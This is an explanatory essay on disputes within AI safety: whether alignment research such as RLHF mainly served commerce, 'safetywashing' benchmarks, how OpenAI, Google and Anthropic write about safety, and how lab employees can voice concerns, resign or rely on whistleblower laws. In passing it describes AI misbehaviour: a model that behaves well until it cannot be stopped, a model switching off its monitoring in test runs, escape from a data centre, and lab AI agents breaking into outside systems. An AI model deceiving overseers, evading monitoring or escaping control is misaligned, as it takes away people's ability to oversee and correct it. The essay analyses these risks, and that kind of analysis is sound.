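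Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. The title of the Sparrow paper described the chatbot as an improvement in alignment. Anthropic's first paper presented a general assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no assistant to make safer, so it built one to have something to align.

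Few of the people who replied disputed this sequence of events. One, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, remembered telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously poor. But Ngo's account rests partly on memory, and not everyone he discusses wanted the same thing. Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped much of this work, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

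People dispute how much difference the alignment researchers made. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible plans for alignment involve people evaluating what an AI does, so someone had to find out how well that works. He expected simple versions to fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because an AI might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. He also thought the work had little commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have produced something very like ChatGPT.

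A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling, since human feedback was roughly the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of that to human feedback. Ngo adds that, according to OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger.

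That comparison is weaker than it looks. It counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already learned from good examples, as Ngo says it had. Beth Barnes, another researcher, also told Ngo that the small model had trained on the preferences of the same group of raters who scored it, which would inflate its score. Ngo later accepted that correcting for this could greatly reduce the small model's advantage, but he still finds it suspicious that Christiano did not discuss the result.

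The other defence is that someone else would have done it. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, would have arrived at human feedback or something as good without any help. This is plausible, but Schulman was also a coauthor of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the leaders of the rival efforts at DeepMind and Anthropic said they were motivated by safety too. If each of them went ahead because the others would, then the people who would have done it anyway were largely from the same community. Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination, and the replies don't really answer him on this point.

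### "Helpful" and "harmless"

Anthropic wanted its assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. An assistant becomes more helpful by understanding what people ask and doing it well, which is also what customers pay for. So a researcher who made the model more helpful could report progress on alignment, and a colleague in sales could report the same change as a better product.

Marks accepts that alignment and capabilities work overlap but thinks this is inherent in the subject. He argues that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so real progress on alignment will almost inevitably make the products more valuable. He also thinks people do worse science if they avoid every question that touches on capabilities. If he is right, the commercial success of alignment work isn't evidence that the label was corrupted, because successful alignment work would have sold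 well anyway.

He also defends the order of the research, arguing that researchers need to know what plain human feedback achieves before they can evaluate more elaborate methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Ngo replies that little work on the elaborate methods followed. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, neither of which went far, and he says Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI systems.

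A LessWrong user called Raemon proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Safety work that helps a product sell is probably worse than useless unless someone can give a specific reason why it isn't. Raemon argued that companies will eventually fix obvious problems because customers and politicians notice them. Safety-minded people who fix them early therefore gain the world little time, and they use up years they could have spent on problems nobody else was going to work on. One commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it but not obvious enough to make the world stop until someone solves it, so work that makes a danger plainer may be worth doing early.

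Ngo looks at the examples used to illustrate "harmless". In an Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the main ones concerned gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy", and opinions on gay marriage. A later paper on deliberately provoking models into bad behaviour listed six kinds of harm in its introduction. Ngo classes three as ideological and two as common pretexts for censorship. Only leaking personal information seems clearly non-partisan to him. He suggests "brand safety" as a less charitable name for the product safety work that grew out of these papers and similar thinking at OpenAI.

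His sorting is debatable. One of the two supposed pretexts was helping with disinformation campaigns, which many people would call misuse. Filters for offensive text may also have been practice for something more serious, and Ngo says most alignment researchers at OpenAI saw them that way. One reader asked whether learning to stop a model from writing pornography was a natural way to learn to stop it from explaining bioweapons. That could be true, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the methods carry over.

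### Whether the label still tells anyone anything

In the comments, Ngo sketched how the drift might have happened. He distinguished three types of research. Type 1 is aimed directly at the hard parts of alignment, type 2 is meant to lead to more type 1, and type 3 is meant to lead to more type 2. He put Christiano's early theory in type 1 and Christiano's work on human feedback in type 2. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for larger language models partly because they would make the human feedback work possible, which makes scaling them type 3. Once people accept type 3 as alignment, building the most powerful model available can count too, on the promise that it will eventually lead to type 1 research, and nobody goes back to check whether it did.

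One step in such arguments was the "overhang", meaning unused potential, such as a stock of fast chips that nobody has yet turned to AI. People worry that someone will exploit it all at once and progress will leap, so using it up early could make later progress slower and less dangerous. Christiano gave this as a reason not to avoid work on human feedback. Ngo replies that safety-minded people have made the same argument for speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, and that speeding up all three leaves hardly anything to hold progress back later.

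His critics say he has misread the overhang argument. It allows that powerful AI will arrive sooner, but holds that each further step from a given level of ability will take longer because there will be fewer spare chips to add. The argument is coherent, but its prediction may not have come true. Even Marks, who finds most of Christiano's reasoning solid, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

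Marks mainly objects to Ngo's conclusion that alignment work made things worse. Showing this requires weighing the good the work did, and he thinks Ngo takes for granted that it did almost none. Marks points out that current models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and that they reason in language people can read. He argues that things could be much worse, and that alignment research may be part of the reason they aren't. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected but attributes most of it to luck.

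When other readers pressed Ngo on this, he said he could not show that the harms had outweighed the benefits, because the comparison depends on guesses about how history would otherwise have gone. He instead proposed a norm that people should treat any justification based on such guesses as a rationalisation, unless the person offering it has shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. One critic replied that reasoning about what would otherwise happen is hard but unavoidable, and that a community enforcing Ngo's norm would demand too much conformity and reject good plans along with bad ones.

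Two readers gave Ngo some reason to doubt his view of people's motives. One pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is no ally of the labs, had publicly praised one of OpenAI's early papers on human feedback. Another explained that Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when pushed too far. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

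The history in his first premise therefore holds up fairly well, and the study of safety benchmarks described below supports part of the second. The charge of rationalisation is the weakest part, since it requires knowing why people believed what they did. His conclusion holds mainly because of the qualifier "robustly". Alignment research may still be good on average, but someone who hears only that a project is alignment research can't tell whether it will make AI easier to control or only help companies sell it.

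Christiano largely agrees about the label, although he defends the work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he asks readers to reject any vague association between progress on human feedback and progress on alignment. Ngo believes the field is repeating the mistake. In a list quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially the attempt to build automated alignment researchers.

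The disagreement now extends to a lab's board. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of that board. One response quoted under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* came from someone who had also been affiliated with OpenAI and feared that this affiliation leads safety researchers to act with less integrity. But Christiano has written that better human feedback is not the same thing as better alignment, so he is also well placed to notice when the company confuses the two.

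### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means making work or a company look safer than it is. The term comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. A company can do it with a policy document full of good intentions, and a researcher can do it by describing a more capable model as a safer one, though the researcher may sincerely believe the description.

A 2024 study called "Safetywashing" compared models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress, with their general capability. For example, four models might have capability scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. If they score 25, 45, 60 and 85 on a test of truthfulness, a developer can expect to raise the truthfulness score by building a more capable model. If they score 50, 30, 60 and 40 on a test of whether they obey their monitors, the correlation with capability is zero, and someone will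 have to work on obedience separately.

A co-author of the study told Ngo in a reply that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capability, including benchmarks for how well a model matches human preferences. A lab could therefore have reported steady progress on those tests while doing only what it would have done for commercial reasons. The correlation is better evidence than anyone's memory that "helpful" and "capable" had merged, at least in what the field measured.

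A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drugs, which benefits patients whether or not anyone calls it safety. The two scores could also rise together even if capability did nothing for safety, because the labs that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. But the high correlation means a funder can't use the benchmark to tell whether her money improved safety beyond what would have happened anyway.

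The researchers therefore recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability instead of just arguing that it is relevant. They also complained that popularity, improvised reasoning and AI companies often set the field's priorities. Two years later one of them was still making the case in the comments under Ngo's essay, where another reader asked whether there were figures for the models of 2025 and 2026. Ngo would judge research by whether it aims at deep understanding and whether honest people are doing it, which is harder to quantify, and he doesn't want a stricter boundary between alignment and capabilities.

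### How three companies write about safety

The companies also define safety for everyone else by publishing so much about it. De and colleagues examined 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results, leaving out duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. They finished collecting documents in July 2025. About half of the documents were updates on policies and committees, and most of the rest were opinion pieces.

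The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and makes some arrangements look natural. Two of them developed categories by coding small samples and comparing results. One of the two then applied the categories to all 75 documents.

They found that the companies spread responsibility widely, over themselves, users, governments and civil society, but seldom made clear who would answer for a particular harm. Google, for example, warned that users might trust an AI system more than it deserves. The companies welcomed regulation in general and were wary of it in detail. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing the law on liability. Comparisons with nuclear power and aircraft testing made AI seem dangerous but manageable in expert hands. (Both of those industries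 have outside inspectors with legal powers.)

The companies described safety as a process that never ends, in which they release a system gradually, watch what happens and improve it. OpenAI wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory. This makes some sense, but it also makes releasing a model part of making it safe, so an engineer who asks for a delay can be told she is holding up safety work. OpenAI also wrote in its charter that advocacy alone would not be enough to deal with AI's effects on society and that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which would make capabilities research a form of safety work too.

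The study has limits, some of which De and colleagues point out. It covers only three companies' public writing, and other readers might interpret the same passages differently. The search terms also partly determined the result, because "responsibility" and "accountability" were among the seven words. The researchers began from a broad idea of safety that includes inclusion and equal access, so a company that uses the word more narrowly may look evasive to them. And a single collection of documents can't show whether the companies' definitions have changed. The study is good evidence of what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want outsiders to understand by safety, but it can't show what their engineers mean by the word at work.

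De and colleagues cite critics who think talk of extinction distracts from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage. Ngo complains of nearly the opposite, that companies spent their effort on reducing offensive language and called it alignment. Both could be right, because a company can choose the meaning of safety that suits the occasion, stressing catastrophe in an essay for governments while its product teams work mostly on preventing rude answers.

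### The case for a broad definition

Ngo's history might lead advocates to reserve "safety" for loss of control. Others want to keep the word broad. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued in 2025 that a broad definition wins allies and that present harms are safety problems too.

It is hard to deny that present harms are a safety issue. If a chatbot encourages someone to kill himself, as a lawsuit reported in 2025 accused ChatGPT of doing, that is a safety failure even though it doesn't threaten humanity's survival. De and colleagues add that technical fixes miss much of what makes people unsafe. For instance, groups who already face discrimination often suffer more harm online and have to do more to protect themselves.

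The argument about allies has some support within the safety community. Some specialists said in interviews that they already regret having dismissed AI ethics researchers. In the replies to Ngo, one reader observed that AI ethicists tend to dislike AI and use it less, and that they haven't accidentally made it more capable. Another had once dismissed such critics but now thought they had seen some things much earlier. If the ethicists avoided the mistake Ngo describes, alignment researchers may have something to learn from them.

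Advocates can also lose allies by defining safety broadly. Ngo sees a political skew in what leading models will and won't discuss, and he thinks the AI safety movement typically excludes half the political spectrum. He thinks the campaign for a pause is much better able to span it. A conservative who believes that "safety" means policing opinions may stop listening before hearing about the risk of losing control of AI.

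The more serious problem is inside the company, where managers can spend a budget shared by six kinds of work on whichever is cheapest or pleases customers most, and still say they have put safety first. A broad definition protects each kind of work only if each has its own staff and line in the accounts. The Future of Life Institute has taken a small step in that direction by asking companies to report product safety separately from forward-looking research.

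In his exchange with Marks, Ngo suggested replacing the words "safe" and "aligned" with the specific properties that a much more capable system would need to keep. For example, an engineer in a launch meeting could ask for two weeks to find out whether the model switches off its monitoring. If she asked only for two more weeks of safety work, her manager could give her two weeks to improve the filters instead. But he may find the specific request easier to refuse, since hardly anyone at an AI company wants to be heard arguing against safety, and one particular test has far fewer defenders.

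## Speaking up inside, speaking in public, or resigning

If the manager refuses the two weeks, the engineer can take the matter to her colleagues, tell people outside the company, or resign. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman divided such responses into exit, which means leaving an organisation that has got worse, and voice, which means trying to change it. An employee who criticises her company on a podcast but keeps working there is using voice, although her managers may see it as disloyalty.

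Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who could easily leave, so the possibility of exit makes voice more effective. But people who have left can't speak in launch meetings, and those who care most about a problem may leave first. Hirschman's third term was loyalty, an attachment that keeps people in an organisation long enough to complain. Shares that employees receive only after several years also keep them there, but give them a reason not to complain.

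### What Nanda and Soares disagreed about

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Samuel Buteau and Mateusz Bagiński urged people who work at AI labs but would privately prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly, and to press their employers to let staff speak without retaliation. They asked everyone else who worries about extinction to praise lab employees who spoke out and to distrust the motives of those who joined a lab and kept quiet. They were also trying to change the safety community's norms, so that lab employees would be expected to justify staying silent.

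Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, replied on LessWrong that he would not do it. Over a long exchange he made roughly this argument:

1. A safety researcher at a lab does good mainly through her research and by influencing particular colleagues and executives.
2. Most of her colleagues never notice what she says in public.
3. Those who do notice may include senior people who worry about the company's image, and they may come to see safety staff as radical troublemakers.
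4. A handful of extra voices won't change the public debate, since Geoffrey Hinton already says such things and many safety staff disagree with them.
5. Memos and good evidence in internal channels reach her colleagues at less risk.

So if she wants to change the lab's culture, she should make her case inside it.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had just published a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt. He argued the opposite:

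1. Politicians and the public judge the danger partly by what people at the labs say and do.
2. From lab researchers they mostly hear optimism about the research, so they infer that the scientists have things under control.
3. Governments won't respond properly while they believe that.
4. If even 12 respected people in one lab said they would rather everyone stopped, the window inside the labs would begin to move, and lab heads might eventually say it too.
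5. This is worth more than any influence the 12 would lose.

So they should say it publicly, even if they carry on working there.

They agreed on more than these lists suggest. Nanda favoured changing the culture inside labs, though he thought it would be extremely hard and could damage the cause if done badly. Soares thought that for a little-known researcher, an honest attempt to change her own lab was probably even better than a public statement. Their remaining disagreement was about what well-known researchers should say when an interviewer asks about their work. Soares wanted them to mention in passing, every time, that the race is crazy and that stopping would be better. Nanda considered a ban politically hopeless and was not convinced it was the best policy anyway, so for him the remark would not have been fully honest.

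### Which premises could be tested

Nanda's second premise is the easiest to check. A researcher could ask a sample of capabilities staff which of their colleagues have spoken publicly about AI risk, and what they said. If hardly any of the staff know, public statements are a poor way to reach them.

His third premise is harder to verify. Nanda inferred from how image-conscious companies usually behave that executives at other labs must have noticed the waves of safety staff leaving OpenAI and what looked to many people like an attempted coup there. Two other people in the discussion had found speaking up less risky than he expected. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic, who called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, said so regularly at work and faced few social consequences, but would not assume the same of other labs. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered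 a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete behind it. These two people may not be typical. Comparing how often executives grant requests from outspoken and quiet teams would give better evidence, though outspoken teams may also ask for more.

A researcher could test Soares's first two premises by giving legislative staff the same briefing on AI risk and telling a random half of them that many lab employees would prefer a halt. Soares's own evidence is that several elected officials had taken the labs' silence as a sign that the danger wasn't real. In September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, more lawmakers responded than after earlier warnings from lab staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).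 This fits Soares's argument, but lawmakers may have been responding mainly to the labs' AI agents breaking into outside systems. The break-ins had been happening for months, and six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits in July.

Nanda also said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for all the labs to be shut down, including their own. Ten months later, the lab employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* had well over a thousand signatures, but it asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, not to stop it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company had helped shape the petition's wording. Many signers were therefore not defying their employer, and Nanda's guess remains untested.

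Soares did not say why 12 people would be enough. They could not change a lab of thousands by numbers alone, so he was relying on their standing and on his belief that the arguments for a halt are plainly right and will spread once someone respected makes them. A lab could test this by anonymously asking employees, before and after such a statement, what they think they could safely say in a meeting.

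Part of the disagreement is moral. Nanda thinks audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking her mind, as in most industries, though he regretted that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from his own interviews. Soares thinks AI is different because companies use alignment research to justify continuing dangerous work, so a researcher who leaves out her real opinion helps mislead people. A survey could measure how much listeners allow for corporate caution, but it couldn't settle how honest she should be with them.

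One reader predicted that a norm of speaking out publicly would pressure people to say things more extreme than they believed. Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification covers this case too. A safety researcher who, to keep her friends, claims to support a ban is falsifying her preferences as much as a colleague who hides her support to keep her job. Buteau and Bagiński replied that they wanted to reward honesty, not to make anyone profess a view. But they also proposed withholding respect from people who said nothing, and an employee with no strong opinion about a ban would have trouble proving that she had none.

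### Memos and demonstrations

The internal memo that Nanda recommends has an advantage over a private complaint because colleagues can see it and one another's replies. Suppose the engineer writes three pages on why the model needs the monitoring test. She describes what the model did, what the test would measure, how much the delay would cost, and what result would make her drop the objection. Before posting the memo in the channel for the whole research staff, she asks three respected colleagues to look for mistakes and add their names. A reader who was waiting for several others to speak first now sees that four people have, and each reply in support adds another.

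An employee's memo can also leak, and the more widely she circulates it, the closer she comes to speaking in public. If it leaked, journalists would present it as a revolt, whatever she intended, and executives might blame the safety team for the headlines.

Nanda's other suggestion was to post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour where many employees will see them. Experienced engineers know that people can coax a model into saying almost anything, so a single frightening screenshot will not convince them. They will want to see the full instructions the model received, a complete log of what it did, and the number of attempts. Colleagues will need to explain the behaviour if the model disabled its monitoring in 7 of 100 runs on an ordinary coding task and they can repeat the test on their own machines. But if it did so once, after someone told it to finish at any cost, they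 will probably trust the next warning less.

Which of these works better depends on why groups change their minds. The former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind thought that most people in an organisation watch one another rather than act on their own beliefs, so a few who speak frankly can have a big influence. For example, the former employee said, years of quiet influence in Washington had mattered little once ChatGPT shifted the Overton window there. Another reader pointed out that this example is better evidence for demonstrations, since politicians had reacted to a product they could try and not to a few brave speakers. The researchers' surveys described earlier fit that reply fairly well. But a demonstration shows only that something is wrong. Someone still has to propose a response, and a colleague who has seen the log may conclude that the company should fix the bug and launch.

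### Conditions before accepting a job

A researcher may never have more influence over a lab than in the weeks between receiving an offer and answering it. The company has decided that it wants her, and its recruiter will have to explain any refusal. An anonymous employee of one lab has published advice on how to use those weeks, which comes down to three steps:

- Before accepting, she tells the recruiter politely that a few changes would make the decision easy, such as more staff for the alignment team or a policy that protects whistleblowers.
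- If she declines, she gives the reason in writing and says what would make her apply again.
- If she accepts, she praises the practice that attracted her in public, so that other companies' recruiters see it.

The first step is meant to win a concession, and the other two are meant to give the company information. One refusal over a missing whistleblower policy is an anecdote, but if eight candidates decline for that reason, the recruiter has a problem to report to her manager. Dario Amodei asks new recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, which works the same way.

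The evidence is thin. The anonymous employee had seen candidates win concessions and had heard recruiters say that such requests influence strategy, but gave no count of successes and failures. A researcher whom several labs want to hire can also ask for changes to a safety plan more easily than a recent graduate with one offer. And a promise to a candidate means little if nobody can check whether the lab kept it. According to Fortune, OpenAI broke even a public and specific promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

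### Letters, boycotts and a walkout

Employees can reduce their individual risk by acting together. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviews what AI researchers and technology workers achieved this way between 2013 and 2019. Several of the clearest cases are from 2018.

| Issue | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A centre at KAIST, a South Korean university, suspected of working on autonomous weapons with an arms company | 50 researchers refused any collaboration with KAIST | KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons |
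| Project Maven, Google's AI work for the Pentagon | 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April | In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles for its use of AI |
| Google's handling of sexual harassment | 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day | Google stopped forcing full-time staff to settle disputes in private arbitration |
| Technology companies' work for US immigration agencies | Employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce published letters | No clear success by the end of 2019 |

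Belfield explains the successes partly by bargaining power, which is each side's ability to harm the other and to withstand harm itself. AI companies depended on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and consumer companies such as Google also feared bad publicity. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told researchers in 2019 that the best thing they could do was "vote with their feet", because researchers were scarce. But few technology workers belonged to a union, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say even after leaving.

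The table can't show how often such campaigns work, because Belfield chose prominent examples, and a letter that managers quietly ignored is less likely to become prominent. The successes also required relatively small sacrifices from the companies. Google could give up one Pentagon contract without changing its main business, but a lab that stopped training larger models would be giving up its main product.

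Winning a decision did not settle the norm either. Two months after Google retreated from Maven, staff learned about Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and had to write another letter. Two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In 2026 employees were again organising over military work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint appeal by staff of the two companies, which were reportedly negotiating for a Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic objected that it would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Organising across rival companies matters when each employer can say that a competitor will take the contract.

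People who write collective letters have to choose between strong wording and a long list of names. The July 2026 petition chose the long list, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It asked for preparations to slow development later, not for a slowdown now. It used the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the threat of extinction. Even someone who doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary could sign it. thezvi, who strongly supported the petition, thought it went about as far as it could without losing signatures. But the list doesn't show how many signatories would have supported a halt.

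Belfield expected universities to train many more machine-learning specialists, which would weaken employees' bargaining power unless demand grew just as fast. The petition describes a different threat, the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believe they may be close to achieving. If they succeed, they will depend less on the researchers who might refuse to do that work, so employees who mean to use their bargaining power may have to do so before then.

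### Whether safety staff give their employers cover

Some critics think worried people should not work at the labs at all. They say executives can use a safety team as cover when legislators propose stricter rules or idealistic graduates wonder whether to apply. The company also gains talented people whose work may improve its products, even if they intend only to make them safer. Soares called the participation of alignment researchers a key enabling factor in the race. He argued that if they all resigned together and said why, policymakers would finally ask what was wrong.

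Nanda doubted this, because policymakers can't easily tell what is alignment research and what isn't. Much of a model's later training consists of getting it to do what people want when that is hard to specify. Most people who do this work aren't thinking about extinction and wouldn't resign, and the company could call them its alignment staff. He may be right about the effect of a mass resignation, but his reply supports much of what critics say about the label, including Richard Ngo's complaint that outsiders can no longer tell from the word "alignment" what a team is for.

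Another defence is that safety staff influence the people around them. A capabilities researcher who has lunch every day with someone worried about losing control of AI will probably take the idea more seriously than one who doesn't. An insider can also keep records and report misconduct, which an outsider can't do. A critic of career advisers who recommend lab jobs accepted the point about records and reporting, provided someone actually reports something. He feared that researchers would go on talking to colleagues about extinction while their company built ever larger models, always waiting for a better moment to resist.

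People sometimes add that someone else would take the job if they turned it down. This is a weak defence of harmful work, because the company usually makes an offer to the person it expects to do the job best, and the next candidate would probably do it less well. It is a better reason to take a job that actually reduces risk, because the next candidate might care less about doing it well.

Buteau and Bagiński worry more about how the job changes the person. Someone who joins to change a company may find at each step that she would lose too much by speaking up just then, until her only reason for staying is that someone worse would replace her. They suggest she ask herself before joining how surprised she would be to learn, some years later, that she had fitted in and pushed less than she planned. If she wouldn't be very surprised, she shouldn't count on her influence as a reason to join.

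Nobody seems to have measured how much having a safety team reassures legislators or recruits, so the size of the cover effect is a guess. It should be smallest for staff who say openly that they would rather the whole industry stopped, since an executive can't easily use them to reassure people. The objection is therefore strongest against safety researchers who follow Nanda's advice and argue in private, unless their private arguments succeed.

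Safety staff can also be wrong. A researcher who once worked for MIRI observed that people in AI safety often have strong and somewhat arbitrary opinions about what a lab must never do, and that Anthropic's leaders had sometimes been right not to feel much pressure from them. A company that gave in to every safety objection from its staff would also make mistakes.

### What a resignation changes

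Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would build AGI responsibly. Soares cited him as proof that a resignation can shift the Overton window. When someone gives up a job and says why, others find it easier to say the same, and outsiders are more likely to believe that the person is sincere. Jan Leike's public complaint about "shiny products" that spring probably reached many more people than it would have in an internal channel.

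Inside the company, though, a resignation can make it harder for everyone who stays to speak up. In the earlier example of a lab of 100, 5 people will speak regardless and 10 more will speak once those 5 have. If the 5 resign, the 10 hear no one speak up at the next meeting and say nothing. The resignations may have the opposite effect if the 5 explain their reasons publicly enough that their former colleagues discover how many people agree with them. Colleagues won't learn this from someone who leaves quietly for a better-paid job.

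Resignations over ethics may be more common in AI than elsewhere in technology. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Most of those departures never made the news. Soares suggested that a researcher first find out whether she has to leave. If her company warns her for calling the AI race insane in an interview, she can ask senior managers whether that is really their policy. They may change it, and if they don't, she has a clear reason to resign and a story journalists can understand.

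### Who controls what employees say

A company can control what the public hears without threatening to fire anyone. According to Nanda, a large company lets employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only as long as it trusts them to avoid remarks that would make a damaging headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before its release, and hosts usually agree because they want to interview other people from the same lab. Researchers also learn to use jargon, such as saying that a model might "self-exfiltrate" when they mean that it might escape from the data centre.

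Nanda didn't expect a lab to fire a researcher for one blunt interview. He thought it would more likely stop approving her interviews, and she would risk her job only if she kept giving them without permission. The public therefore hears mainly from more careful speakers, without the lab having to punish anyone. He also warned against reading too much into this, because the staff who approve interviews are responsible for protecting the company's image and don't decide how much testing a model needs.

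OpenAI went much further with people who were leaving. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* recounts Vox's May 2024 revelation that departing employees had to sign an aggressive non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. When few former employees criticised OpenAI, neither outsiders nor remaining staff could tell whether they were satisfied or bound to silence, and the staff might well have taken the silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

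Kokotajlo refused to sign. He apparently gave up a large stake in the company, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech's Blind Spots* (2026), which doesn't say how large. After Vox published its findings, Altman said that he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents. Kokotajlo's refusal and Vox's investigation had made the practice indefensible within weeks. It probably helped that the demand was narrow. Few people at OpenAI would have wanted to defend taking back a colleague's shares for criticising the company, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

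In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. It asked AI companies for four things:

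- no agreements that stop employees from criticising the company over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

None of these would itself slow AI development, but they would make it less risky to argue for slowing it. In Kuran's terms, they would change people's incentives to speak rather than their opinions. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the following month, but the scandal at OpenAI may have influenced that decision as much as the letter did.

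### What the law protects

Legislators have since turned part of the letter's second and fourth requests into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks. It also lets those employees sue, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Companies must tell staff about these rights and give them an anonymous way to report. Once an employee has shown that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

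The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of a "covered" employee as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester on the biological weapons team should qualify, but a product engineer who comes across the same evidence may not. Khalid (2026) reports in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* that internet freedom advocates say legislators weakened the law too much for it to protect whistleblowers effectively.

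Other states are following. Illinois passed protections that take effect in January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a narrower Connecticut law that focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers. New York's attorney general has invited people who work at AI companies to send her confidential complaints, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

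Employees have no equivalent federal law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Its chief sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic has also proposed protecting whistleblowers in its draft of a federal AI law, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

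Under the Senate bill, an employee would need to show only that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, and she could get her job back with double back pay. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but list people it would leave exposed. An outside evaluator who found that a lab had misreported her results might have no protection from that lab, since she doesn't work for it. A foreign researcher could still fear losing her visa. A senior employee couldn't be sure of recovering her unvested shares, which may be worth far more than her salary. The bill also protects someone who reports a danger only if the company has failed to respond to it "appropriately", a term the bill doesn't define. Gitau and colleagues expect companies to argue that almost any response was appropriate.

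They also point out that the bill covers reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the public. They would extend it to public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Even so, whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation or a specific danger, and much of what Soares wants researchers to say is an opinion about the whole industry. An engineer fired for telling a regulator that her company hid a dangerous test result may have a case, but these laws probably won't help her if the company stops inviting her to meetings because she said on a podcast that every lab should stop.

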